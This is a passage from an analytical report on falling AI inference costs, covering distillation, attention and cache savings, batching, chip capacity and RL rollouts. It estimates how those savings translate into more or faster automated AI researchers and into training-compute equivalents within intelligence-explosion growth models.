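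Suppose a distilled model matches an older model's score with a quarter of the active parameters, while better attention and serving software halve the cost per parameter. The price falls to an eighth. Two of the three halvings come from the smaller model, and attention accounts for only part of the third. In the actual data, cost per parameter fell relatively little among high-quality models, which suggests that most of their price decline came from reductions in model size.

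The cost per parameter is only a rough guide to attention savings. Mixture of experts reduces the number of active parameters in the feed-forward networks but leaves the cache unchanged, so reading the cache costs more per active parameter even if attention is no less efficient.

Input and output token prices suggest that smaller caches did not drive the price decline. Smaller caches mainly make decode cheaper, so if they had driven the decline, output prices should have fallen faster than input prices. Instead, *How Fast* found that input prices fell almost twice as fast. Faster prefill kernels might explain some of this. The evidence is weak, though, because providers choose how to divide their charges between input and output.

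Competition can lower prices without any technical progress. If running a model costs $1 per million tokens and the provider cuts its price from $10 to $2, the price falls fivefold while efficiency stays the same. Such cuts can continue only until the profit margin is gone. *The Price of Progress* reports that models scoring 40–60% on GPQA-Diamond suddenly became much cheaper while open models in that range did not, and suggests that competition may be the cause. Using open models' prices reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since their providers may also change their profit margins.

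Batching, where one set of chips serves many users at once, has a similar effect. Tom's Hardware explains that a provider gets the most tokens from each GPU by serving many clients together. Each read of the weights then serves all of those users.

Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 show how large this effect can be. With *B* simultaneous users and an average text of 8,500 tokens, the rack moves 500/*B* + 0.265 gigabytes for each token it produces. A provider that grows from 10 simultaneous users to 100 therefore cuts its memory traffic from 50.3 gigabytes per token to 5.3, without changing its model, chips or software.

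However, batching gains are hard to separate from cache savings, because a smaller cache for each user leaves room in memory for more users. In the Llama 2-13B example on eight TPU chips, reducing the cache to a fifth of its size raised the maximum batch from about 16 users to 64. If a provider lowers its price after such a change, part of the apparent batching gain comes from the change to attention.

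A cleaner test keeps the model and the chip fixed and changes only the software. InferenceMAX, a public benchmark, tracks how fast standard models run on different chips as the serving software improves. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, say that new chips bring a jump in performance each year, while software improves it continuously. Such a test would capture the gain from a faster attention kernel, but not from a model designed with a smaller cache, because the model is fixed.

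The software gains can be large. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that improvements to its TensorRT-LLM library made GB200 systems up to five times faster in four months on work that needs quick responses. This is a vendor's best case. NVIDIA credits several changes, including faster kernels, more direct communication between GPUs and less idle time between kernels, so attention can account for only part of the gain.

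### Growth in the capacity of chips

Hardware can also improve faster for inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, 18 November 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, might look like the result of better attention software.

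It comes from the chips instead. Li calculates capacity with an index he introduced to compare chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. It depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers. It doesn't account for how mature the software is or how efficient particular models are.

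Better software and smaller caches therefore account for none of the 1.8. Epoch AI compared all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with those sold by the second quarter of 2026, and most of the difference came from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the estimated capacity for agents but only 50% of peak arithmetic, so they could serve about 2.7 times as many requests per unit of peak arithmetic as the other chips combined. A GB300 has eight times the estimated agent capacity of an H200, but its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The published figures do not show how much of the gain came from memory, links or low precision.

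How much of the estimated capacity a developer turns into actual output depends partly on software. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The 4.6-fold growth estimate also has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, because nobody knows exactly how many chips companies have sold.

Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. Moving from NVIDIA's GB300 to its VR200 should raise capacity per GPU about 2.2-fold, while moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised it eightfold.

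*The Price of Progress* divides price declines by a hardware trend and attributes the rest to algorithms. If that trend follows the cost of arithmetic, it misses part of these improvements in memory and links, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. The error could be considerable for agents with long histories, because chips' performance on that work improved almost twice as fast as their arithmetic performance. It should be smaller for short test questions, although providers generally set prices for a mix of customers rather than one benchmark.

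A forecaster also can't multiply the 4.6-fold growth by the savings from a new attention method. Part of Blackwell's advantage comes from holding and reading large caches. If a model needs much less cache, arithmetic or the reading of weights may become the limit, and the extra memory then helps less. To find the combined gain, the forecaster would have to run the new model on both generations of chips and compare how many tokens they produce.

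## Cheaper inference as more automated researchers

The most direct way for cheaper inference to enter the feedback loop is through the number of AI researchers that a developer can run at once:

number of AI researchers = inference compute ÷ compute per researcher

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) bases its model of AI research on this formula. If a new attention method reduces the compute per researcher by a factor of *k*, the same chips can run *k* times as many researchers. Compute here has to mean chip time, not FLOP, because a smaller cache mostly reduces the time chips spend waiting for memory during decode.

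An AI researcher also uses chip time for work other than decode, such as reading new files. If decode takes 60% of its chip time and becomes four times as efficient, the total falls to 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55% of what it was, so the developer can run 1.8 times as many researchers on the same chips rather than four times as many.

### Copies or speed

A developer can also use the saving to make each researcher faster. A researcher's speed depends on how long each decode step takes. In Erdil's model of inference, this is

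step time = delays + the larger of (bytes read ÷ bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ arithmetic speed)

The delays come from starting programs on the chips and exchanging results between them. Bandwidth and arithmetic speed are totals for all the chips that share the work. The chip time per token is the step time multiplied by the number of chips and divided by the number of users. A provider can therefore sell cheaper tokens by putting more users on fewer chips, but each user then receives tokens more slowly.

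If chips could exchange results without delay, using eight times as many could generate tokens four times as fast at only twice the cost per token. But the chips have to exchange results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. With short texts, these delays take up so much of each step that doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the step by at most about 20%. A smaller cache would shorten it even less, because most of the memory traffic with short texts comes from the weights.

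The cache matters much more with long texts. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. When a user has 100,000 tokens of text, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, but all users share them, so with more than about seven users the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache costs $6.06 per million tokens, and adding more users doesn't reduce this. A cache a quarter of the size would cut this to about $1.50.

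Suppose a developer has 32 H100s in four machines and uses them to run AI researchers on this model, each with 100,000 tokens of text. Each machine has enough memory for the weights and 11 caches, so the developer can run 44 researchers. A new attention method then cuts each cache to a quarter of its size with no loss of quality. The table shows some of the developer's options.

| Cache | Arrangement | Researchers | Tokens per second each, without delays | With delays |
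|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11 on each machine | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Quarter | 44 on each machine | 176 | 41 | 35 |
| Quarter | 11 on each machine | 44 | 77 | 57 |
| Quarter | 44 sharing all four machines | 44 | 165 | 71 |

*Calculated from Erdil's figures for bandwidth and delays. Real speeds would be lower.*

The developer can run four times as many researchers at the old speed, or the same number at about twice the speed. Without delays, they could run four times as fast. The exact tradeoff depends on the hardware, and newer racks that link 72 chips closely should let the developer gain speed while giving up fewer researchers.

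Latent attention leaves less room for further savings from shrinking the cache. In Erdil's model, latent attention's extra arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck once texts reach about ten thousand tokens. When that happens, a smaller cache would let more users fit in memory but produce few extra tokens, unless the method also reduced the arithmetic, as sparse attention does.

Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil found that his model fits the speeds and prices of commercial providers if the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Customers would then pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. The fit is loose and based on ordinary commercial use, and AI research could be different.

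### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Quadrupling the number of researchers usually less than quadruples the rate of progress, because some will have the same ideas and some will have to wait for others' results. Growth models represent this with the exponent λ from the equation in the first section, where the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ for *L* researchers. If λ is 0.5, raising the number of researchers from 1,000 to 4,000 multiplies the rate of progress by 4^0.5 = 2, and raising it a hundredfold multiplies the rate by 10.

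The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. With λ at 0.3, four times as many researchers would make progress 1.5 times faster, and with λ at 0.8, three times faster.

Extra speed avoids this penalty. If every researcher thinks twice as fast, the whole group gets through the same sequence of ideas and replies in half the time. In the Mistral example, the developer could choose between four times the researchers and twice the speed, and with λ at 0.5 either choice doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ would favour speed, and a higher one copies. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for training runs. If they spend half their time waiting, doubling their thinking speed makes them only 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as productive.

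Even when the rate of progress doubles, one saving gives only a single boost and does not keep the loop accelerating.

### A ceiling on parallel work

A constant λ may overstate how much extra researchers speed up progress, because it implies that a developer could progress as fast as it liked by adding enough of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He imagines a team of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

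Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore puts a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide up work and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then either the available effort or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

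Suppose a project has 1,000 AI researchers and can use at most 2,000 at once. A fourfold gain in inference efficiency would let it run 4,000, but it could use only 2,000 of them. With λ at 0.5, progress would be about 2^0.5 = 1.4 times faster, instead of 4^0.5 = 2 times faster without the limit. If the project already had 2,000 researchers, adding more would not help, and the developer would do better to use the gain to run the existing ones faster.

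The ceiling could matter a lot for attention savings, because they would come when AI researchers were already plentiful. Chan and colleagues expect a developer to have the equivalent of millions of researchers, and it might struggle to find useful work for four times as many.

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. First, experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. Each step of a training run builds on the previous one, so extra chips mostly let a developer run more experiments at once. Second, AI researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

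Automated researchers should coordinate more easily than human ones. A new copy can start with the same weights and text as an existing one, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once, when AI systems take over from people. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI systems are less varied than human teams, but developers could eventually make them much more varied.

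Progress after that depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but he stresses that hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can run in parallel. To measure this, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

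### When experiments are the bottleneck

Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes how two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used two weeks of idle computing time to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. In this version, the agents tried to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser and related settings. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H200s. The best run needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

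Those runs would cost $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price Erdil uses for the slightly older H100. Cheaper tokens would have reduced the cost of the agents' thinking but not the cost of the runs. Suppose tokens account for 30% of a research project's cost and training runs for 70%. Cutting the price of tokens to a quarter then cuts the total cost by 22.5%, so a fixed budget pays for about 1.3 times as much research.

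METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts the cost of both tokens and experiments when it compares AI agents with people (METR, 2026). It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents at a task. METR estimates very roughly that people working on the NanoGPT speedrun need $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. Cheaper tokens would raise the horizon, but less so if agents spend most of their budget on experiments.

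A shortage of experiments slows research less if extra thinking can make up for it. Researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 20% more compute per worker when σ is 2, and about 5% more when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0, they keep the ratio fixed, like a haulage company that needs one driver for each lorry.

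A standard formula combines compute for experiments (*C*) and research labour (*L*) into one research input:

F = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The equal weights are a simplification. The table shows the factor by which research input grows when labour increases and compute for experiments stays fixed, before any penalty for parallel work.

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
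|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 2.58 matters little for a fourfold saving, but it matters a great deal for a feedback loop that repeatedly multiplies the number of researchers. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu get the same condition for an explosion as the simple model, λ greater than β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because λ multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed β. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps the research input, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. In that case a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

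### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got a σ of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute could easily replace labour.

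Whitfill and Wu then considered whether research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more compute, so a company with more research compute may not be able to run more of them. They therefore measured research compute relative to training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. On this measure, the companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments even though experiments had become more expensive relative to labour, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

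The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. They warn that their research compute estimates in particular could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites.

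In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument. He works through a case where ρ is −0.2 (σ is 0.83), in which the formula caps the speed-up in software progress at about 30-fold, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A developer close to that cap would still make a year's progress in about 12 days, so a bottleneck of this strength need not slow progress much early on.

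Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates of ρ are a good guide here. They mostly describe modest changes in how ordinary firms combine workers with machines and buildings, while a software intelligence explosion would increase research labour enormously. And he argues that very capable AI systems could reorganise research to need less compute, for instance by getting more out of small experiments.

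Whitfill and Wu's model can represent this last reply. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest training run, the compute for one such run is enough for a thousand experiments. They hold this fraction fixed, in effect assuming that AI researchers are no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI researchers were better and kept improving, they could keep relieving the bottleneck.

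But that requires smarter researchers, and a smaller cache by itself only provides more or faster copies of the same ones. More copies could spend longer planning each experiment, which helps if σ is fairly high but adds little if σ is close to zero.

### Which experiments become cheaper

The elasticity estimates treat research compute as a single quantity, but some experiments consist mostly of inference. To test a new way of coordinating agents, for example, an automated researcher runs the agents on many tasks and scores the results. Attention savings reduce the cost of running both the test and the researcher that designed it, because both use inference.

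| Experiment | What takes most of the chip time | Effect of a smaller cache | Effect of a faster attention kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents on long tasks | producing tokens with long histories | much cheaper | somewhat cheaper, mainly in prefill |
| Scoring a model on short multiple-choice questions | reading the questions | little change | little change |
| Trying a new optimiser or architecture | training a model from scratch | no change | cheaper, especially with long texts |

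Grouped-query and latent attention do little to speed up pretraining experiments, which have no growing cache to read. FlashAttention does speed them up, and sparse attention can too when the training texts are long. Reinforcement learning benefits partly from grouped-query and latent attention, because they speed up generating the rollouts that the model then learns from.

Suppose a method cuts the compute needed for long-text inference to a quarter. If all of a developer's experiments are agent tests, the same chips can run four times as many automated researchers and four times as many experiments. The research input then rises fourfold whatever the value of σ, and if λ is 0.5, the rate of progress doubles. If all the experiments are pretraining runs, only the number of researchers rises. The research input then rises by a factor of 1.9 and the rate of progress by a factor of 1.4 if σ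 is 0.83, and neither rises if σ is 0.

Real research programmes mix the two, and AI companies rarely publish the proportions. More efficient attention would most help research on agents, evaluation and other ways of using finished models, and would be less help in the search for better architectures and optimisers. A developer whose AI researchers were mostly waiting for training runs could still benefit by running the same number of researchers on fewer chips and using the freed chips for training.

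## Converting inference savings into training compute

Developers can also use more efficient inference to let each model reason for longer, which often raises capability as extra training would. They can use it in training too, because much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating text. Most forecasts use training compute, so it helps to know how much extra training compute would match an inference saving.

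### The exchange rate

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines how far training compute and inference compute can replace each other at a fixed level of performance. In repeated sampling, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a filter or test picks out the best. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, could match its performance with a tenth of the training compute by using about 30 times as much inference compute. Overtraining makes the opposite trade. The developer trains a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which takes more training compute for a given quality but less compute per answer.

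As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Combining techniques might save two or three orders of magnitude, but many of them interfere with each other.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, drew on this work in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He puts the benefit of one order of magnitude of inference at 0.5 to 1 order of pre-training, and suggests the formula

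effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

though he warns against relying on it too much.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, based on how many tokens leading reasoning models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders. The difference in inference FLOP could be smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and so use less compute per token.

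| Evidence | Orders of inference | Equivalent orders of training | Training per order of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1.45 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Search in the board game Hex, weak play | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Search in Hex, strong play | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond | 1.16 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Overtraining | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

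*All rows except GPQA-Diamond come from Villalobos and Atkinson.*

The exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the developer's starting point. Increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude usually replaces less than one order of magnitude of training compute. Overtraining reduces inference compute, but requires 1.7 orders of magnitude more training compute for each order of magnitude saved.

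### A conversion formula

As an illustration, suppose that capability depends on training compute *T* and inference compute per answer *I* as follows:

capability = a ln T + b ln I

The ratio b/a is then the exchange rate in the last column of the table. If a new attention method makes inference *k* times cheaper, the same chips can provide *k* times as much inference per answer, and capability rises by b ln k. To get the same rise from training, the developer would have to multiply training compute by

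k^(b/a)

The saving can also be compared with an increase in the whole compute budget. For a fixed number of answers, the best division gives a share a/(a+b) to training and b/(a+b) to inference. Capability then rises with (a+b) times the logarithm of the budget, so a *k*-fold saving is worth as much as multiplying the budget by

k^(b/(a+b))

| b/a | Inference 4 times cheaper: equivalent training | Equivalent budget | Inference 10 times cheaper: equivalent training | Equivalent budget |
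|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 3.2 |

The same division of the budget appears in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a developer uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. It could get the same performance by using 10 on each, which would cut the total from 101 to 20. When the exchange rate is near one to one, total compute is therefore lowest when training and inference get similar amounts. If 0.7 orders of magnitude of training replace one of inference, training gets 59% of the budget.

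OpenAI's figures at the time roughly fitted this. It was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens at three times the compute per token. However, Epoch AI notes that the result could fail if developers run out of known ways to save inference compute, and that it leaves out the tighter limits memory bandwidth puts on inference.

The best shares don't depend on *k*. A developer that already divides its budget well would therefore keep the same number of chips on inference after a saving, and let its models reason for longer. If it instead kept the amount of reasoning constant and moved the freed chips to training, training compute would rise only by a factor of

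1 + (b/a)(1 − 1/k)

If b/a is 0.7 and inference becomes ten times cheaper, this is 1.6. It can't exceed 1.7, however cheap inference becomes. So the 5.0 in the table is a gain in capability, expressed as the equivalent increase in training compute, and the developer gets it only if the model can make good use of ten times as much inference.

### Cheaper inference and overtraining

More efficient inference also changes which model is worth training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough additional text to match that quality saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of total training and inference compute.

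At the usual two FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP of inference, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. If each token took a quarter of the compute to process at inference, the saving would fall to 0.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than the extra training requires. The developer would then use less compute overall by training the larger model for a shorter time.

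Developers have been overtraining their models more. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models, relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends, falls by 42% a year. Meta trained Llama 2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, compared with the 20 that the rule recommends.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found a further reason to overtrain when models make many attempts at each problem. They fitted a single law to model size *N*, training tokens *D* and number of attempts *m*:

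loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/m^γ

The other letters are constants estimated from 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 49.9% of the passages with 27 attempts. A model with 455 million parameters, the best of those that followed the Chinchilla rule, succeeded on 27.3% with two attempts. The two models had the same training compute, and their attempts used the same inference compute.

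These results count an answer as correct if any attempt succeeds, and the inference budget counts only two FLOP per parameter, which leaves out the cache. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion by including memory traffic. It multiplied the traffic by the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch a unit of data, then added the result to the count of arithmetic operations.

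Small models then look much less efficient, because their caches are large relative to their weights. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, about three times the size of its weights. Qwen3-32B has about 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes of cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, within the Qwen3 family, developers should first spend extra compute on a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer reasoning or more attempts.

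The two results are compatible, since Roberts and colleagues tested much smaller models on short tasks. But the results imply that the best model size and amount of training depend on the kind of inference saving. Reducing inference compute by the same factor for every token favours larger models with less overtraining. Shrinking the cache mostly helps small models that generate a lot of text, so it makes overtraining more attractive.

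Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that sparse attention reached the same accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, with up to 8.6 times less compute, according to their cost model. At an exchange rate of 0.7, that would be equivalent to up to 4.5 times as much training compute. AIME is a favourable case among reasoning tasks because the answers are long and easy to check.

### Where the conversion fails

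In the logarithmic formula, each tenfold increase in inference adds the same amount of capability without limit, but real curves flatten. In Roberts and colleagues' law, for example, more attempts can remove only the last term of the loss. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every half-year examined, although this number was usually higher for newer models. Epoch AI puts the range over which training and inference can replace each other at "often a few orders of magnitude".

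Once a model stops benefiting from more inference, further savings can only free chips for other uses. In the earlier example, the saving would then be equivalent to at most a 1.6-fold increase in training compute, rather than 5.0-fold, excluding any benefit from running more copies.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Testing every attempt with a program preserves that 63% chance, but choosing one at random is still right only 1% of the time. This is why six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute when checking takes little compute. When checking takes a lot, the most that can be traded is 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute.

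Even the figure for tasks whose answers are easy to check is uncertain. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and in an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. In AI research, an agent can quickly test whether a new attention kernel is correct and fast, but not whether a research direction is promising.

How well inference can replace training also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token, but on a customer service test, the smaller model gained more.

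The value of *k* depends on how a forecaster measures inference savings, and it is usually smaller than the factor by which the cache shrinks. In the example of Kimi K2.6 with 800 users, halving the cache made decoding 1.17 times faster with short texts and 1.76 times faster with long ones. At an exchange rate of 0.7, these speedups are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.12 and 1.49. A forecaster who measured inference in FLOP would find no gain.

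Long reasoning weakens the conversion further. Each new token requires the model to read the cache of all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a chain of reasoning quadruples the total amount read. When these reads use most of the inference budget, making them *k* times more efficient allows a chain only √k times as long on the same budget. If capability depends on the number of tokens in the chain, the equivalent training compute falls to k^(b/2a), or from 5.0 to 2.2 for a tenfold saving at a rate of 0.7. Separate attempts of fixed length avoid this penalty because the resources they need rise only in proportion to their number.

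### Faster reinforcement learning

Cheaper inference speeds up reinforcement learning directly. In each round, a model generates answers, or rollouts. The system scores them and then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a share *s* of the time goes to generating rollouts and that stage becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

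Measured values of *s* vary widely. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% to 87% for three workloads at Moonshot AI, including 87% for Kimi K2. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports over 80% for coding but only 30–40% for some video tasks. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for a task in which another language model judges the answers.

Rollouts take a larger share of training time when answers are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with a 16,000-token limit on answers, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% at 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest shares for a large text model. Using Qwen3-32B and text lengths copied from commercial traffic, it found a share of 49%, or 58%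 with longer reasoning.

| Workload | Rollout share | Speed-up if rollouts are 4 times faster | If 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some video tasks | about 35% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, commercial text lengths | 49% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Answers judged by a language model | 71% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 87% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 |

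A smaller cache may not speed up the whole rollout stage. In the Qwen2-VL-72B workload, a few very long answers accounted for nearly half of the rollout time, while most of the chips were mostly idle. With so few answers in progress, the chips spend more time reading weights than caches. If a smaller cache made the first half of the stage four times faster and left the second half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1.3 times, compared with 1.9 times if the whole stage were four times faster.

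Better scheduling reduces this problem. *KV4-RL* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that starts new answers as soon as others finish. In one comparison, this raised the average cache in use nearly eightfold. Each decode step took 4.5 times as long, but the chips produced 1.8 times as many tokens per second. With so many answers in progress, cache reads became the largest demand on the chips.

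Park and colleagues then stored most of the cache in 4 bits per number instead of 16. Over 400 rounds of training with Qwen3-8B, rollouts became 1.80 times faster and full rounds 1.27 times faster. By the formula, rollouts took about 48% of each round before the change. The other stages took about two-thirds of each round after it, so even instantaneous rollouts would make rounds only another 1.5 times faster.

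Compressing the cache can also harm learning, because the model generating the answers then behaves slightly differently from the one being trained. With plain 4-bit storage, Park and colleagues' model finished 5.2 percentage points lower on a mathematics test. Keeping the first few and the most recent tokens in 8 bits nearly closed the gap.

*Sparse-RL* (2026) reports that deleting parts of the cache made training collapse until the team discarded unusual answers and reweighted the rest. *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?* (2026) describes another correction, with which a model that kept half its cache stayed close to the full-cache version. Grouped-query and latent attention avoid this mismatch between generating answers and learning from them, since the model uses the same attention for both.

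Reinforcement learning is also only part of training. If it takes half of the total chip time, the 2.9-fold speed-up for Kimi K2 in the table makes training 1.5 times faster overall. Chip time is a better measure than FLOP here, because Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve only 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training.

Scaling up reinforcement learning may also improve performance less than scaling up inference by the same factor. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

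By that rule, increasing reinforcement learning by some factor is worth as much as increasing inference by the square root of that factor. Suppose rollouts cost a quarter as much and a developer uses the 2.9-fold speed-up to do 2.9 times as much reinforcement learning. The extra training is worth as much as a 1.7-fold increase in inference, while users of the finished model get four times as much inference for the same price. The developer could instead use the speed-up to finish training sooner, which would help if long training runs were slowing the feedback loop.

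### Whether inference costs persist

Ord argues that this makes further progress expensive to use. When OpenAI first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, most of the gain came from letting them think about 30 times longer. Reinforcement learning made this possible, and it added little to the cost of training at first because it used far less compute than pre-training. But once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time they use the model rather than once during training.

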